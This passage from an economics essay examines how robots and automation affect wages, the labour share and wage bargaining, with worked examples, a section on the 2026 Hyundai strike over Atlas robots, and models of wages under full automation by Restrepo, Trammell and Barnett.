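The offset depends heavily on the assumed cost saving. In the last row of the table, where the robot saves half the cost, the lost rent cancels only 52% of the saving. Acemoglu and Restrepo took the 30% from their research on industrial robots and applied it to software and other machines because they had no separate figures for those. They also treat rents as fixed, so the man in the car plant can't keep his job by offering to work for $23.

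### Evidence that the lost jobs paid rents

For every 10 percentage points of its tasks that a group lost to automation, pay fell by about 16% among its lower-paid members but by 25% to 30% between the group's 70th and 90th percentiles of pay. At the 99th percentile, it fell by about as much as at the bottom. Weaker demand for the group's labour would not by itself explain these differences, because it should reduce all members' pay by a similar percentage.

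Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that, in the groups most exposed to automation, the lower-paid workers had no rents (pay above what they could earn elsewhere) to lose, many higher-paid workers did, and a few at the very top held jobs that no machine could do. Pay within these groups became more equal because good jobs disappeared, even as the groups fell further behind others.

They also checked directly whether workers had moved out of jobs with high rents. Nobody can observe a rent, so they used four indirect signs of one:

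| Sign that a job pays a rent | Estimated rent in the displaced jobs |
|---|---|
| Similar people earn less in other industries and occupations | 39% |
| People who lose such a job earn less in the next one | 20% |
| Few people leave it for another job | 28% |
| Few people quit it without another job to go to | 45% |

The evidence on quitting helps to rule out the possibility that the $27 job paid more because it was unpleasant, since people have no special reason to keep a job whose higher pay only makes up for bad conditions. When Acemoglu and Restrepo used a 1977 survey of working conditions to remove such extra pay from the first two estimates, they dropped only to 37% and 19%. Their central estimate is 35%, but the range is wide enough to make a difference to the productivity figures.

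The lost rents fall entirely on the workers who held the jobs and others in their group. A welder who becomes a driver can pass on part of his group's loss by competing with other drivers, but nobody else bears the $7 he lost when he left the plant. That makes a large difference to the estimates for people without degrees:

| Estimated effect of automation on real wages, 1980–2016 | Without lost rents | With lost rents |
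|---|---|---|
| All workers | +4.5% | +0.5% |
| Men without a college degree | −2.4% | −8% |
| Women without a college degree | +2.4% | −2.2% |

The real wage of men without degrees fell by 6.5%, so other changes must have offset a little of automation's effect. If rents were 50%, which is higher than any of the four estimates, automation would have lowered even the average wage, by 0.7%.

There is some evidence that workers lost more rents early in the period than later, as one would expect if firms automated the jobs with the highest rents first. Acemoglu and Restrepo do not consider this evidence conclusive.

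### Two estimates of automation's part in inequality

The 2025 paper attributes 52% of the rise in inequality between groups since 1980 to automation. The earlier range of 50% to 70% measured something different, so the 52% figure isn't necessarily a downward revision.

The range of 50% to 70% is how much of the variation in wage growth between groups of workers is associated with differences in the tasks they lost. When Acemoglu and Restrepo repeated this comparison in 2025, lost tasks accounted for 66% of the variation on their own and 53% after adjustment for other influences.

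The 52% comes from a model of the whole economy, which includes the gains from cheaper production. It also includes competition between displaced workers and other workers, which spreads the losses and narrows the wage gaps between groups. The matching figure from their earlier model was 50%.

Of the 52 percentage points, 42 come from weaker demand for labour and 10 from lost rents. The earlier model assumed competitive labour markets without rents, and Acemoglu and Restrepo think some of the effect attributed to weaker demand in that model came from lost rents.

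### Factory jobs in the middle of the pay scale

*Robots and Wage Polarization* (Adachi, 2024), which isolates the effect of industrial robots, also finds that people in middle-paid work fell behind. It uses records of robots shipped from Japan, which supplies about a third of the world's robots. The records list what each kind of robot is for, such as welding, so Adachi could work out how far robot prices had fallen for each occupation.

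Wages in production and material-moving jobs grew more slowly where robots became cheaper. Adachi estimated that the elasticity of substitution between robots and workers, which measures how easily robots replace people, was about 3 in these occupations. It was close to 1 in other occupations, so cheaper robots hardly change how firms there divide their spending between the two. Adachi's estimates for factory work are at the top of the range that Berg, Buffie and Zanna had inferred from older data.

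Production and material-moving jobs were mostly in the middle of the pay scale in 1990. These workers cost enough for a robot to save money, and much of their work was repetitive. A cleaner may earn too little for a robot to save money, and a surgeon does work that industrial robots cannot do.

Adachi estimates that robots raised the ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay in the middle by 6.4% between 1990 and 2007. If a well-paid worker earned $40 an hour and a worker in the middle earned $20, this would be like raising the higher wage to $42.56 and leaving the lower one unchanged. Part of the increase came from gains at the top, because more productive factories need more people in other occupations.

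That is a large effect for a country that had fewer than two robots per thousand workers. The estimate comes from a model and measures the wage gap between occupations rather than the real wage in any of them. Adachi also cites Anders Humlum's research on firms that import robots, which found that robots raised the average real wage but that their effects varied widely by occupation.

### Pay and productivity in Europe

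In Europe, workers in industries with more robots have received a slightly smaller share of the value they produce. Oleš, Prettner and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and the Wedge between Wages and Productivity*, examined up to 14 sectors in each of 23 countries from 1995 to 2020. For each sector, they divided value added per worker by the average real wage, then checked whether this ratio was higher where there were more robots per worker.

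The ratio of the value workers add to what they are paid was slightly higher when there were more robots per worker. Doubling the number of robots per worker was associated with a ratio about 0.4% to 0.6% higher. If a worker adds €60,000 of value a year and earns €30,000, the ratio is 2. A 0.5% rise would take it to 2.01, or about €150 a year less in pay for the same output. Even ten times as many robots per worker would be associated with a ratio only about 2% higher.

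Whether robots caused the difference is less certain. Oleš and colleagues tried to rule out purely European reasons for buying robots by predicting each sector's robots from those in the same sector in the United States, South Korea and New Zealand. Seven of the eight versions of this test gave a positive estimate, but only three of those were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the eighth was negative. They describe the support for their hypothesis as "qualified".

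The result is compatible with Madoń's finding that relative wages rose in European sectors that added robots. If a sector's output per worker grows by 10% and its wages by 8%, its workers are better off but receive a smaller share of what they produce.

### Who receives the income that workers do not

When labour's share of income falls, a larger share goes to people who own shares in the firms that use or make the robots, the loans that paid for them, or the land under the factory. The more capital a worker owns, the more that worker recovers as an owner.

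Suppose income per worker stays at 100 and the labour share drops from 60% to 59%. Income from capital then rises from 40 to 41. A worker who earns the average wage and owns the average amount of capital loses 1 in wages and gains 1 in profit, interest and rent. A worker on the same wage with a tenth of the average capital gains only 0.1, and is 0.9 worse off. One with ten times the average gains 10, and is 9 better off.

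Autor and Kausik call capital ownership "highly uneven" and conclude that a falling labour share necessarily makes income and wealth more unequal. This holds even if the average wage rises, as their theorem allows. Workers who live from pay cheque to pay cheque have almost nothing invested outside their pension funds, so most of them resemble the person with a tenth of the average or less.

Much of the money that firms spend on robots pays local specialists to install, program and maintain them. The money a firm saves by replacing a welder can therefore go toward a technician's salary rather than to shareholders.

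### The American labour share in 2026

Employees received 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Commerce Department. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Corporate profits reached a record share in the same quarter, International Business Times reported.

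Only part of the other 50.4% went to shareholders, because gross income also includes the money needed to replace worn-out machines and buildings, taxes on production, and everything self-employed people earn. Much of what self-employed people earn is pay for their work.

In the Bureau of Labor Statistics series, workers' share of output fell from 63.9% at the start of 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*) to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Workers would have received 21% more in 2026 if their share had stayed at its 2000 level and output had been the same, although output might have been lower if firms had automated less.

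Industrial robots can account for only a small part of this fall. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's comparison of American industries, one more robot per thousand workers lowered labour's share by about 0.8 percentage points, and the country added about 1.7 robots per thousand workers between 2000 and the end of 2024. If the result for industries holds for the whole economy, the increase lowered the labour share by

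1.7 × 0.8 ≈ 1.4 percentage points,

or about an eighth of the 11.1 points it lost.

The most recent drop has even less to do with robots. Crosby reports that the share fell from 53.7% to 52.8% in a single quarter of 2026, while corporate profits rose by 9%. The number of robots in American factories cannot have changed much in three months.

### Trade, market power and weaker unions

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery together account for about half of the differences between American industries in how the labour share changed after 1987. Robots alone account for less, and the remaining differences have other causes.

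Trade can lower the labour share when a firm starts buying parts abroad, because the wages of the people who used to make them drop out of the country's income while the firm's profit stays. In the European data, trade does not explain the link with robots. When Oleš and colleagues accounted for each sector's imports, their estimate for robots hardly changed, and sectors that imported more did not consistently have a wider gap between productivity and pay.

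Imports can also destroy jobs that pay rents. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite an earlier study in which lost rents accounted for 15% to 33% of the amount by which trade widened the pay gap between American graduates and other workers from 1976 to 1990. Lost rents account for about a fifth of automation's effect.

A firm with market power can raise its prices without losing many customers, so its profits grow while its payroll stays the same. Economists also point to customers moving to a few very large companies that spend little of their income on wages. Record profits could result from either of these or from automation, and the national accounts do not separate profit made with robots from profit made by overcharging.

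Automation requires machines and software, whereas a firm can raise its prices without buying anything, so the amount of equipment firms have can help tell the two explanations apart. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation raised capital relative to output by about 28% between 1980 and 2016, close to the rise of about 30% in official data. This favours automation as an explanation for those years, although firms may also have bought equipment that didn't replace workers.

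Weaker unions could lower the labour share without any change in technology, because employers would pay less for the same work. In their 2021 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that neither the decline in union membership nor market power appeared to play a major role in American wage inequality. But the labour share can fall without any change in inequality between groups, as it would if every worker lost bargaining power and took a 5% pay cut.

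The causes also overlap. If a union had raised pay in the car plant to $27 and the plant then bought a robot to avoid paying that wage, one economist could blame automation for the lost $7 and another could blame the decline of the union. Adding their estimates together would count the same loss twice.

### Do the owners take the gains?

Alquist's complaint in *R.U.R.* about the shareholders' dividends has some support. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model of robots in the United States, income from capital rises while the average wage falls. Labour's share of income has fallen a long way since 2000, and the people who own most of the capital have benefited, but robots have caused little of that fall so far.

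Over longer periods, competition can take the gains from owners. The 2025 model assumes that firms can buy any amount of equipment at a constant price, so the savings from automation lead to lower prices. The workers who gain are those whose tasks machines did not take. Workers with postgraduate degrees lost few tasks and could buy more with their pay, while many workers without degrees lost more in wages than they gained from cheaper goods.

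Science fiction has mostly overlooked these winners. In *Elysium*, the rich own everything and almost everyone else is poor. *Player Piano* is closer to the American evidence. Its engineers and managers benefit from automation because machines cannot yet do their jobs, and most of the people they have displaced did manual work.

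## How robots change wage bargaining

A robot can lower pay even if no employer buys it, because an employer who could use a robot instead needs the worker's agreement less and can hold out for a lower wage.

### A robot that nobody buys

Suppose a worker produces $40 an hour and could earn $20 elsewhere, and the employer has no other way to get the work done. If they agree on a wage, together they gain $20 an hour, which economists call the surplus. If the worker and employer split it equally, the worker earns $30 an hour and the employer keeps $10.

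Now a robot comes onto the market that would earn the employer a net $14 an hour in place of the worker. The surplus from a deal falls to 40 − 20 − 14 = $6. Each side gets what it could have had without a deal plus half of the surplus, so the wage drops to $23. The employer keeps $17, which is more than the robot would earn, and so doesn't buy it.

| Employer's gain from using the robot instead | Surplus from a deal | Wage |
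|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20 | $30 |
| $6 | $14 | $27 |
| $14 | $6 | $23 |
| $20 | $0 | $20 |
| $24 | None | The robot takes the job |

A robot that produces the same $40 an hour as the worker and leaves the employer $14 must cost $26 an hour. The worker ends up with $23 an hour, so bargaining can push pay below the robot's cost, which is the ceiling Wiener described.

Assuming an equal split may exaggerate how much robots lower wages. At a wage of $30, the employer already keeps $10 and would lose money by switching to a robot that yields $6. A worker who knows this has no reason to accept $27. A worker facing the $14 robot could refuse to go below $26, the wage that leaves the employer with the same $14.

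If the worker insists on more than $26, say $30, the employer will buy the robot, as some firms do when the minimum wage rises. Strong unions may also lead firms to automate. *Bargain your share* (2023), a comparison of countries, found that stronger bargaining power generally went with a higher labour share, but with a lower one in transition economies. The paper's suggested explanation, which it doesn't test directly, is that multinational companies there responded by automating.

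The threat of replacement therefore lowers workers' pay but protects their jobs. *The AI Layoff Trap* describes the extreme case, in which people keep their jobs but earn little more than it would cost to replace them with machines. Firms then lose customers because wages are low, even without layoffs.

### Leduc and Liu's model

*Robots or Workers?* (Leduc and Liu, 2020) builds the threat of automation into a model of the American economy. Firms in the model spend time and money looking for workers. A firm with an unfilled job first finds out what a robot would cost, and buys one if the gain is large enough. Otherwise it advertises for a worker. If it can't agree on pay with an applicant, it can still automate the job later. This option makes an unfilled job less of a problem for the firm, so applicants accept lower wages.

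Robots are most worth buying in a boom, when firms can sell everything they make. The threat of replacing workers with robots is therefore strongest when low unemployment would normally help workers get a raise. Leduc and Liu use this to explain why American wages grew slowly in the 2010s despite very low unemployment.

From 1985 to 2018, the ratio of vacancies to unemployed people fluctuated about 40 times as much as real wages did. The model, fitted to data on unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity from those years, reproduces this. Without automation, the ratio in the model fluctuates only about 9 times as much as wages.

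The San Francisco Fed's *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019), a summary by the same two economists, reports that the labour share fell from 63% in 2000 to 56% in 2018. They estimate that it would have fallen only to 59.5% without the rise in automation, so automation accounts for about half of the fall. In their model, automation also lowers unemployment, because firms create more jobs when they know that a robot could fill them if nobody suitable applies.

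Half is far more than industrial robots alone could explain, judging by Acemoglu and Restrepo's results. Leduc and Liu inferred automation from wages and the other three series, not from robot counts, so something else that held pay down in good years could look like automation. They checked one alternative, a model with no robots in which workers have less bargaining power, and it matched the data less well.

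### Evidence from workers' pay

Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, used American pay records to study how the threat of automation affects wages. He compared occupations using an index of how easily machines could do the work. Wages were lower in occupations that were easier to automate, and they rose less with experience. He concluded that automation could have a large effect on wages even if only a few firms adopt it.

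The wage effect was larger where unions were stronger, and the bargaining example suggests why. If a union wins three-quarters of the surplus for the worker, the wage is $35 without the robot and $24.50 with it, a loss of $10.50 instead of $7. A worker who already earns only the $20 available elsewhere has no extra pay to lose. Workers who accept lower wages under the threat of replacement lose some of the same extra pay that displaced workers lose, but keep their jobs.

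This evidence is limited because machines have already begun to do many of the jobs they could do, and employers may have moved some of those jobs abroad. An index of what is technically possible cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the threat of automation.

German evidence is less clear. Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, estimated that the average manufacturing plant paid workers 79 cents for each extra euro of value they added. If the threat of robots helps employers, this figure should fall in areas more exposed to robots.

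On average, employers' power over workers hardly changed, but it did grow over those in routine jobs in parts of East Germany where unions were weak. This seems to contradict Arnoud, but both findings could be right. A strong union gives its members more to lose to automation, but it may also be able to stop an employer from using the threat to automate. Byambasuren's measure of exposure comes from robots that firms had installed, so it can't fully isolate the threat's effect either.

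Employers could plausibly hold down wages by threatening to replace workers with robots, but nobody has measured this effect cleanly. Comparisons between towns miss it if employers everywhere can make the same threat.

### Workers who are hard to replace

Automation can also strengthen workers' bargaining position. For example, a technician might keep a line of robots running. The line brings in $100 an hour, the robots cost $20 an hour, and the technician could earn $30 an hour elsewhere. If the firm could return the robots at any time, the surplus would be $50 an hour, and an even split would give the technician a wage of $55.

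But a firm that has bought the robots has to pay for them even when they are idle. Without the technician it loses $20 an hour, which raises the surplus to $70 and the wage to $65. The more a firm has spent on machinery, the more a stoppage costs it.

This works only if the technician is hard to replace. If somebody equally good would start tomorrow for $35, the wage falls to $32.50. A firm that expects its technicians to hold out for more may also buy fewer robots.

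Byambasuren found hints that robots in Germany reduced employers' power over workers in non-routine office and technical jobs, but the estimates were too imprecise to be sure. In the model in *There is power in general equilibrium* (2023), automation can weaken workers' position, but faster productivity growth generally strengthens it.

Samsung's memory chip workers won bonuses worth almost $400,000 each in May 2026 by threatening to strike (Pearl, 2026, *A South Korean Labor Union Is in Revolt Over Robots*). Samsung was making enormous profits from the AI boom, so the deal doesn't show how much of the workers' leverage came from working with expensive machines.

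### Hyundai's strike over pay and Atlas

Hyundai's South Korean workers negotiated in 2026 over robots that had not yet arrived. The company plans to start using the humanoid robot Atlas in Georgia in 2028 and then at its other plants, but as of July 2026 it had set no date for South Korea.

After 11 rounds of talks, 92% of the Hyundai union's 39,668 members voted in June to authorise a strike, according to *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026). The union wanted a veto over robots as well as more money. Carscoops' *The AI Robots Won’t Strike, So Hyundai’s Workers Did It First* reported that by July the union was also demanding formal negotiations before any robots arrived and protection of workers' incomes. Hyundai's head of domestic production replied that past strikes had brought only lost output, lost wages and public criticism.

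Hyundai Motor workers stopped work 15 times between 13 July and 21 August, for 60 hours in total. The last stoppage was their first full-day strike in ten years. Because the plants run two shifts, production stopped for about 120 hours. Industry sources put the loss at around 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales (The Korea Times, *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal*, 2026). Hyundai's own estimate was lower, at more than 1 trillion won (Lee, *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, 2026).

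The two sides reached a deal on 25 August:

| What the union asked for | What it obtained |
|---|---|
| A veto over robots | Information about new projects, and talks about their effect on employment |
| A salary in place of hourly pay | Not among the reported terms |
| Retirement at 65 instead of 60 | A later retirement age, but only if the law changes |
| Profit sharing tied to annual earnings | A bonus of 400% of monthly pay plus 12.7 million won, and 15 shares |
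| Higher base pay | 100,000 won more a month, or 4.1% |

Hyundai also promised to hire 500 technical workers by 2028. AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026) describes the employment clause as an agreement to discuss the matter, and the clause does not guarantee anyone's job.

Members approved the deal without much enthusiasm. *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원* (최, 2026) reports that 61.55% of voters, or 48.4% of all members, were in favour. *Hyundai Motor and Union Reach Tentative Wage Agreement After 111 Days* (The Korea Daily, 2026) values the deal at 40.84 million won per member, about $29,500. That comes to about 1.6 trillion won for the whole membership.

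The union won a lot of money but very little control over robots. The workers clearly still had bargaining power despite the plan for Atlas, perhaps because the robot was years away and they could stop the plant immediately. Nobody can tell whether they would have won more without the plan.

Pearl wonders whether the union raised the issue too early, since humanoids may disappoint and leave workers in a stronger position. But if Atlas works well, Hyundai will need a deal less each year, and the union's best chance of winning protection will have been before the robots came.

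### The United Auto Workers' demand

The United Auto Workers (UAW), the main union at American carmakers, has so far only made demands about automation. Its president, Shawn Fain, described AI and robotics as a growing threat to manufacturing jobs at the union's convention in Detroit in June 2026. The union wants workers to share in the productivity gains, and wants guarantees that automation won't simply mean fewer jobs, according to Carscoops' *The UAW Says AI Robots Are Coming For Auto Jobs*. Carmakers say higher productivity keeps their factories competitive, particularly against Chinese manufacturers.

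Carscoops expects automation to become a major issue in future contract talks. Fain began a new four-year term in October, according to the UAW (2026), so he will have time to pursue the issue.

General Motors' Factory ZERO in Detroit is a symbol of the dispute. It has about 50 collaborative robots, which are designed to work alongside people, and GM recently laid off more than 1,000 workers who made electric vehicles. The robots can't explain most of those layoffs, because 50 robots would replace about 150 people if each did the work of three, the figure Acemoglu and Restrepo used.

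### What unions can put in a contract

A veto takes away the employer's threat, so in the bargaining example the wage returns to $30. It need not keep out every robot, because the employer can pay the worker to accept one that is productive enough. Suppose a better robot would leave the employer $24 an hour. Together with the $20 the worker could earn elsewhere, that makes $44, compared with $40 without the robot. If the employer paid the worker $12 an hour to agree, both would be $2 better off. No such payment would work for the $14 robot, because it would leave the two of them with only $34. But the talks could fail and keep out a useful robot, or the company could build its cars somewhere else, such as Georgia, where a veto in Ulsan would not apply.

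Under a job guarantee, the employer can buy the robot but can't dismiss the worker. The $14 robot then pays off only if the worker can move to another task that brings in more than $26 an hour. This supports the pay of current staff and slows automation, but it doesn't help people the firm has yet to hire. Huetsch, an economist who studies unions and automation, argues that when layoffs are expensive, firms hire fewer young people instead, as German manufacturers did, and start shrinking their workforce before the machines arrive.

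The effect of retraining depends on what it teaches. If a course raises what the worker could earn elsewhere from $20 to $24 an hour, the wage rises from $23 to $25. The job also becomes easier to automate, because a robot needs to net the employer only $16 an hour to replace the worker, down from $20. If the course instead makes the worker $4 an hour more productive in the current job, the wage also rises to $25, but a robot has to net the employer $24 an hour. An employer would rather pay for the second course, but the first is more help to a worker who is going to lose the job anyway.

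Shorter hours can spread the remaining work among more people, but either the employer pays more per hour or each worker earns less. A worker on $23 an hour earns $920 in a 40-hour week. Keeping that income in a 36-hour week requires $25.56 an hour, just below the $26 at which the employer would switch to the robot. In a 35-hour week it requires $26.29, and the robot becomes cheaper. Replacing hourly pay with a salary, as Hyundai's union wanted, also raises the cost of each hour worked if the company later cuts hours. If weekly pay falls along with hours, the employer has no more reason to switch to the robot than before, but each worker takes home less.

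Profit sharing does the least to discourage automation. If workers receive a tenth of profits after the cost of the robots is deducted, the owners keep nine-tenths whether or not they automate, so they still gain most from the more profitable choice. If the contract doesn't deduct that cost, owners pay for the whole investment but receive only part of the return, so they will buy fewer robots. Profit sharing also makes workers' income less certain, since it falls in a bad year. A scheme that pays only current employees gives nothing to a welder replaced by a robot, unless the welder also holds shares.

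## Wages if robots could do every job

Retraining, job guarantees and changing trades help workers only while some work remains that robots can't do. Most science fiction about robots assumes full automation, in which machines can do every task that people now do for pay. Economists disagree about whether wages would then rise, stagnate or fall below what a person needs to live.

### Why industrial robots cannot settle it

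In the wage studies, a welder who lost his job to a robot could still move to work that robots couldn't do, but under full automation robots could do that work too.

Projecting past results forward can also mislead. Take the version of the task model in which firms can rent any number of robots for 0.5 units of output each:

| Share of tasks robots do | Wage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 30% | 1.35 |
| 50% | 2 |
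| 90% | 512 |
| 100% | 1 |

As the number of robots grows, the few tasks they can't do become extremely valuable. A wage of 512 would take about 9,200 robots per worker, so it is not a forecast. Once robots can do the last tenth of tasks as well, one more robot adds as much output as one more worker, which is 1 unit. Firms then bid up the rent for a robot to 1, and a worker earns the same. Wages climb until robots do 90% of the tasks, so the earlier trend would not have helped anyone predict the drop.

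### Restrepo's model

Pethokoukis bases his optimism on *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025). Restrepo built the task model with Acemoglu and sits on an economic advisory council of the AI company Anthropic. He assumes that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to turn computing power into any kind of useful work, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing without limit.

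Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Essential work, which he calls "bottleneck" work, must expand for the economy to keep growing, and its price rises without limit if it doesn't. His examples include producing food and energy, and advancing science. The economy can keep growing without more non-essential work, such as hospitality, crafts or customer support.

In the long run, computers do at least part of every essential kind of work. Suppose only people grew food and computers did everything else. The supply of everything else would grow with computing power while the supply of food stayed the same. Food would become more and more valuable until automating farming became worthwhile.

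If robots can do every job, a worker earns the value of the computing power that he or she saves. If it takes 50 units of computing to do an hour of an accountant's work, and each unit could otherwise produce $1 worth of goods, the accountant earns $50 an hour. If the supply of computing doubles, the economy produces far more, but an hour of accounting still saves only 50 units.

Non-essential work can stay entirely in human hands, but its pay has the same ceiling. Suppose it would also take 50 units to replace a hotel receptionist who earns $30 an hour. Hotels would keep the receptionist at that wage, but would automate the job if the pay rose above $50 an hour.

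If robots could do every job, machine work and human work could each produce output without the other, and total output would be the sum of the two. Suppose each unit of either produces 100. With 1 unit of machine work and 1 unit of human work, output is 200 and labour's share is 50%. If machine work grows to 99 units, output rises to 10,000. The worker still earns 100, but labour's share falls to 1%.

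By Restrepo's figures, this is still some way off. He puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would therefore have 80,000 to 8 million times the capacity of all the computers. Computing power would have to double 16 to 23 times to match them, although good software may need much less computing than a brain to do the same job. Restrepo cites a possible 10⁵⁴ operations a second in the very long run, which would make the human contribution negligible.

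He also argues that workers as a group can't end up with less than they earned before AGI, because they could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. In a competitive economy, their total pay must be at least as high as what they could produce there. Some workers' wages could still fall, even if the total rises.

How suddenly wages change depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, workers move out of each task gradually and total wages rise smoothly. If computing power is plentiful but the software doesn't exist yet, a breakthrough can automate a task suddenly. Workers whose last remaining task is automated this way always take a pay cut, because their high pay came from being the only ones who could do it.

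### Objections, robot bodies and energy

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), replying in *Discussion*, accept much of the model but find the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no computing power, but today's economy is already partly automated, and some people earn high wages because machines can't yet do their work. In the table above, workers who start with no robots lose nothing under full automation, while those who start at 90% lose almost everything.

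They also question the model's assumption that workers would be paid what they add to output. If the owners of AI systems became rich enough to dominate politics, they might change the rules in their own favour. Computing power also may not keep growing as it has. Improvement in microprocessors' performance per dollar slowed from 48% a year in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013, although other kinds of chips kept improving for longer.

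*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) objects that the limit on growth is the cost of having people check machines' work, rather than the cost of automation. It argues that without enough checking, machines would produce work that looks useful but does damage. But if only people can do the checking, robots can't yet do every job, and the checkers could become very well paid.

A robot plumber needs a body and electricity as well as computing. Restrepo treats computing power and energy as a single bundle. This simplification matters little if factories can produce more of everything in the bundle, but some parts may become cheaper faster than others. Suppose an hour of work by a robot plumber costs $13 for computing, $6 for the body and $1 for electricity, while an hour of work by an AI accountant costs only the $13 for computing. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the most a human plumber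 could earn per hour falls from $20 to $8.30, and the most a human accountant could earn falls from $13 to $1.30.

Manual workers could therefore do better than office workers for a time. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme case in which AI makes the US economy 32% larger by 2030. Compared with a world without AI, pay in occupations that rely on thinking ends up 11.5% lower, while other wages grow faster.

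*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) treats software and physical equipment, including computers and robots, as separate inputs to production. In its model, once software can do all the thinking, scarce equipment limits growth, and in the longer run almost all income goes to whoever owns it. The share that goes to AI software shrinks towards zero.

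Wages also depend on who builds the robots. Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, show that labour's share of income tends to zero if robots can make more robots without human help and some households save enough. If making robots always takes people, higher wages make robots more expensive, which slows automation. In one of their examples, if each robot can do at most half of a worker's job, robots never come into use and workers keep half of all income. If each robot can do more than half, labour's share tends to zero.

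### When land or materials run short

The wage stayed at 100 in the earlier example because nothing limited production except machines and people. Thompson and colleagues mention rare earth minerals, space and energy as things that could still be scarce. Suppose land earns 20% of income and nobody can make more of it. Output is then proportional to

land^0.2 × (machine work + human work)^0.8.

The same growth in machine work now has a very different result:

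| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Machine work | 1 | 99 |
| Human work | 1 | 1 |
| Output | 250 | 5,716 |
| Wage | 100 | 46 |
| Income of machine owners | 100 | 4,527 |
| Income of landowners | 50 | 1,143 |
| Labour share | 40% | 0.8% |

Total work grows fifty-fold on the same land, so each unit of work has a fiftieth of the land it had before and produces less. The wage falls by about 54%, although the economy grows to almost 23 times its earlier size.

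Workers can't escape this by moving to a zone without AGI, because they would have to pay the new price for land there. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails in this case. Wages and land income combined would still rise, as he points out and as they do here, from 150 to 1,189, but the increase would benefit only those workers who own land.

How far wages fall depends on the scarce input's share of income. According to research that Growiec and colleagues cite, natural resources earn less than 5% of income. At 5%, the wage in the example would fall by 18% instead of 54%, and a 22% improvement in technology would make up for it. But the formula holds land's share of income constant. If robots and people can't easily make do with less land, that share will grow as land becomes scarcer, and wages will fall further.

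### Why theory gives no single answer

The economist Philip Trammell sorted out which assumptions lead to which result. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025), he asks whether doubling all machines and workers would double output, and whether machines replace people perfectly or people still add something of their own:

| If machines and workers double, output | Machines replace people perfectly | People still add something |
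|---|---|---|
| Less than doubles | Wages fall | Uncertain |
| Doubles | Uncertain | Wages rise |
| More than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

The top row applies when land is scarce. The bottom row could apply if a larger economy allowed more specialisation. Trammell thinks the middle row is a reasonable approximation for an economy not too different from today's.

Trammell argues that employers could still pay decent wages even if a robot could do the same job with a kilowatt-hour of electricity, which many people doubt. A kilowatt-hour would then produce a lot of valuable goods, so it would be expensive. Wiener's ceiling on wages, the cost of using a robot instead, would still apply, but it need not be low. The owners of power stations would become rich, but that alone wouldn't make workers poorer.

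If robots replace people perfectly and output doubles along with machines and workers, the wage depends on how much a robot costs to build. Robots are like new workers who need tools, buildings and vehicles, and investors put money into robots or equipment, whichever earns more. Suppose equipment receives a third of income, and each worker had $100,000 worth of it before the robots came. Trammell's formula then gives these results for a robot that does as much as one person:

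| Price of a robot | Equipment per worker or robot | Change in wage |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $200,000 | +26% |
| $200,000 | $100,000 | 0 |
| $50,000 | $25,000 | −37% |
| $30,000 | $15,000 | −47% |

Cheaper robots are worse for wages in this scenario because investors buy so many of them that other equipment becomes scarce. Today's humanoid robots cost about as much as the lowest price in the table, but they can't do most jobs.

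Wages can fall even if people still add something of their own. In Trammell's example, as in the immiseration in the model of Sachs and colleagues, investors move money from workers' equipment into production that needs no workers. If a third of the income from production with workers goes to equipment, making production without workers four times as productive halves the wage, unless workers also become twice as productive.

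### Wages below subsistence

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research group Epoch AI, puts the chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to stay alive at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. These figures are personal guesses rather than results from a model.

In the short run, he expects AI workers to multiply faster than the factories, roads and railways they need. AI could also speed up invention enough to keep wages rising for many years. But he thinks invention must eventually slow down. If productivity grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress stops, each additional robot leaves less land and energy for everyone else, and wages fall.

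Before the Industrial Revolution, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because people died, workers became scarce, and pay recovered. Robots remove this limit because they don't need food. Barnett argues that if a robot can do a person's job with less energy than the person needs, competition can push pay below the price of food. Food may also become more expensive, since landowners could use their land for computers instead of crops.

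Some economists reply that even if robots are better at everything, people can specialise in the work where their disadvantage is smallest and trade with robots' owners, and both sides will gain. This is the principle of comparative advantage. Barnett accepts it but says it doesn't guarantee a living wage. If an hour of someone's work saves a robot's owner ten cents, the two can still make a deal, but the wage will be at most ten cents an hour.

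In the land example, suppose a worker earns $25 an hour and needs $2 to survive. If land always receives 20% of income, the total amount of work done by machines and people would have to grow about 300,000-fold before the wage fell to $2. If land always receives 5%, it would have to grow about 10²²-fold. Barnett's argument is therefore more convincing for the distant future than for the next twenty years, unless something much scarcer than land limits production.

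Low wages need not mean poverty, as Barnett also stresses. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) predicts that wages will collapse while living standards rise sharply, because people also have income from other sources. Barnett and his colleagues have an interest in this view, since their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs.

### Work that people want people to do

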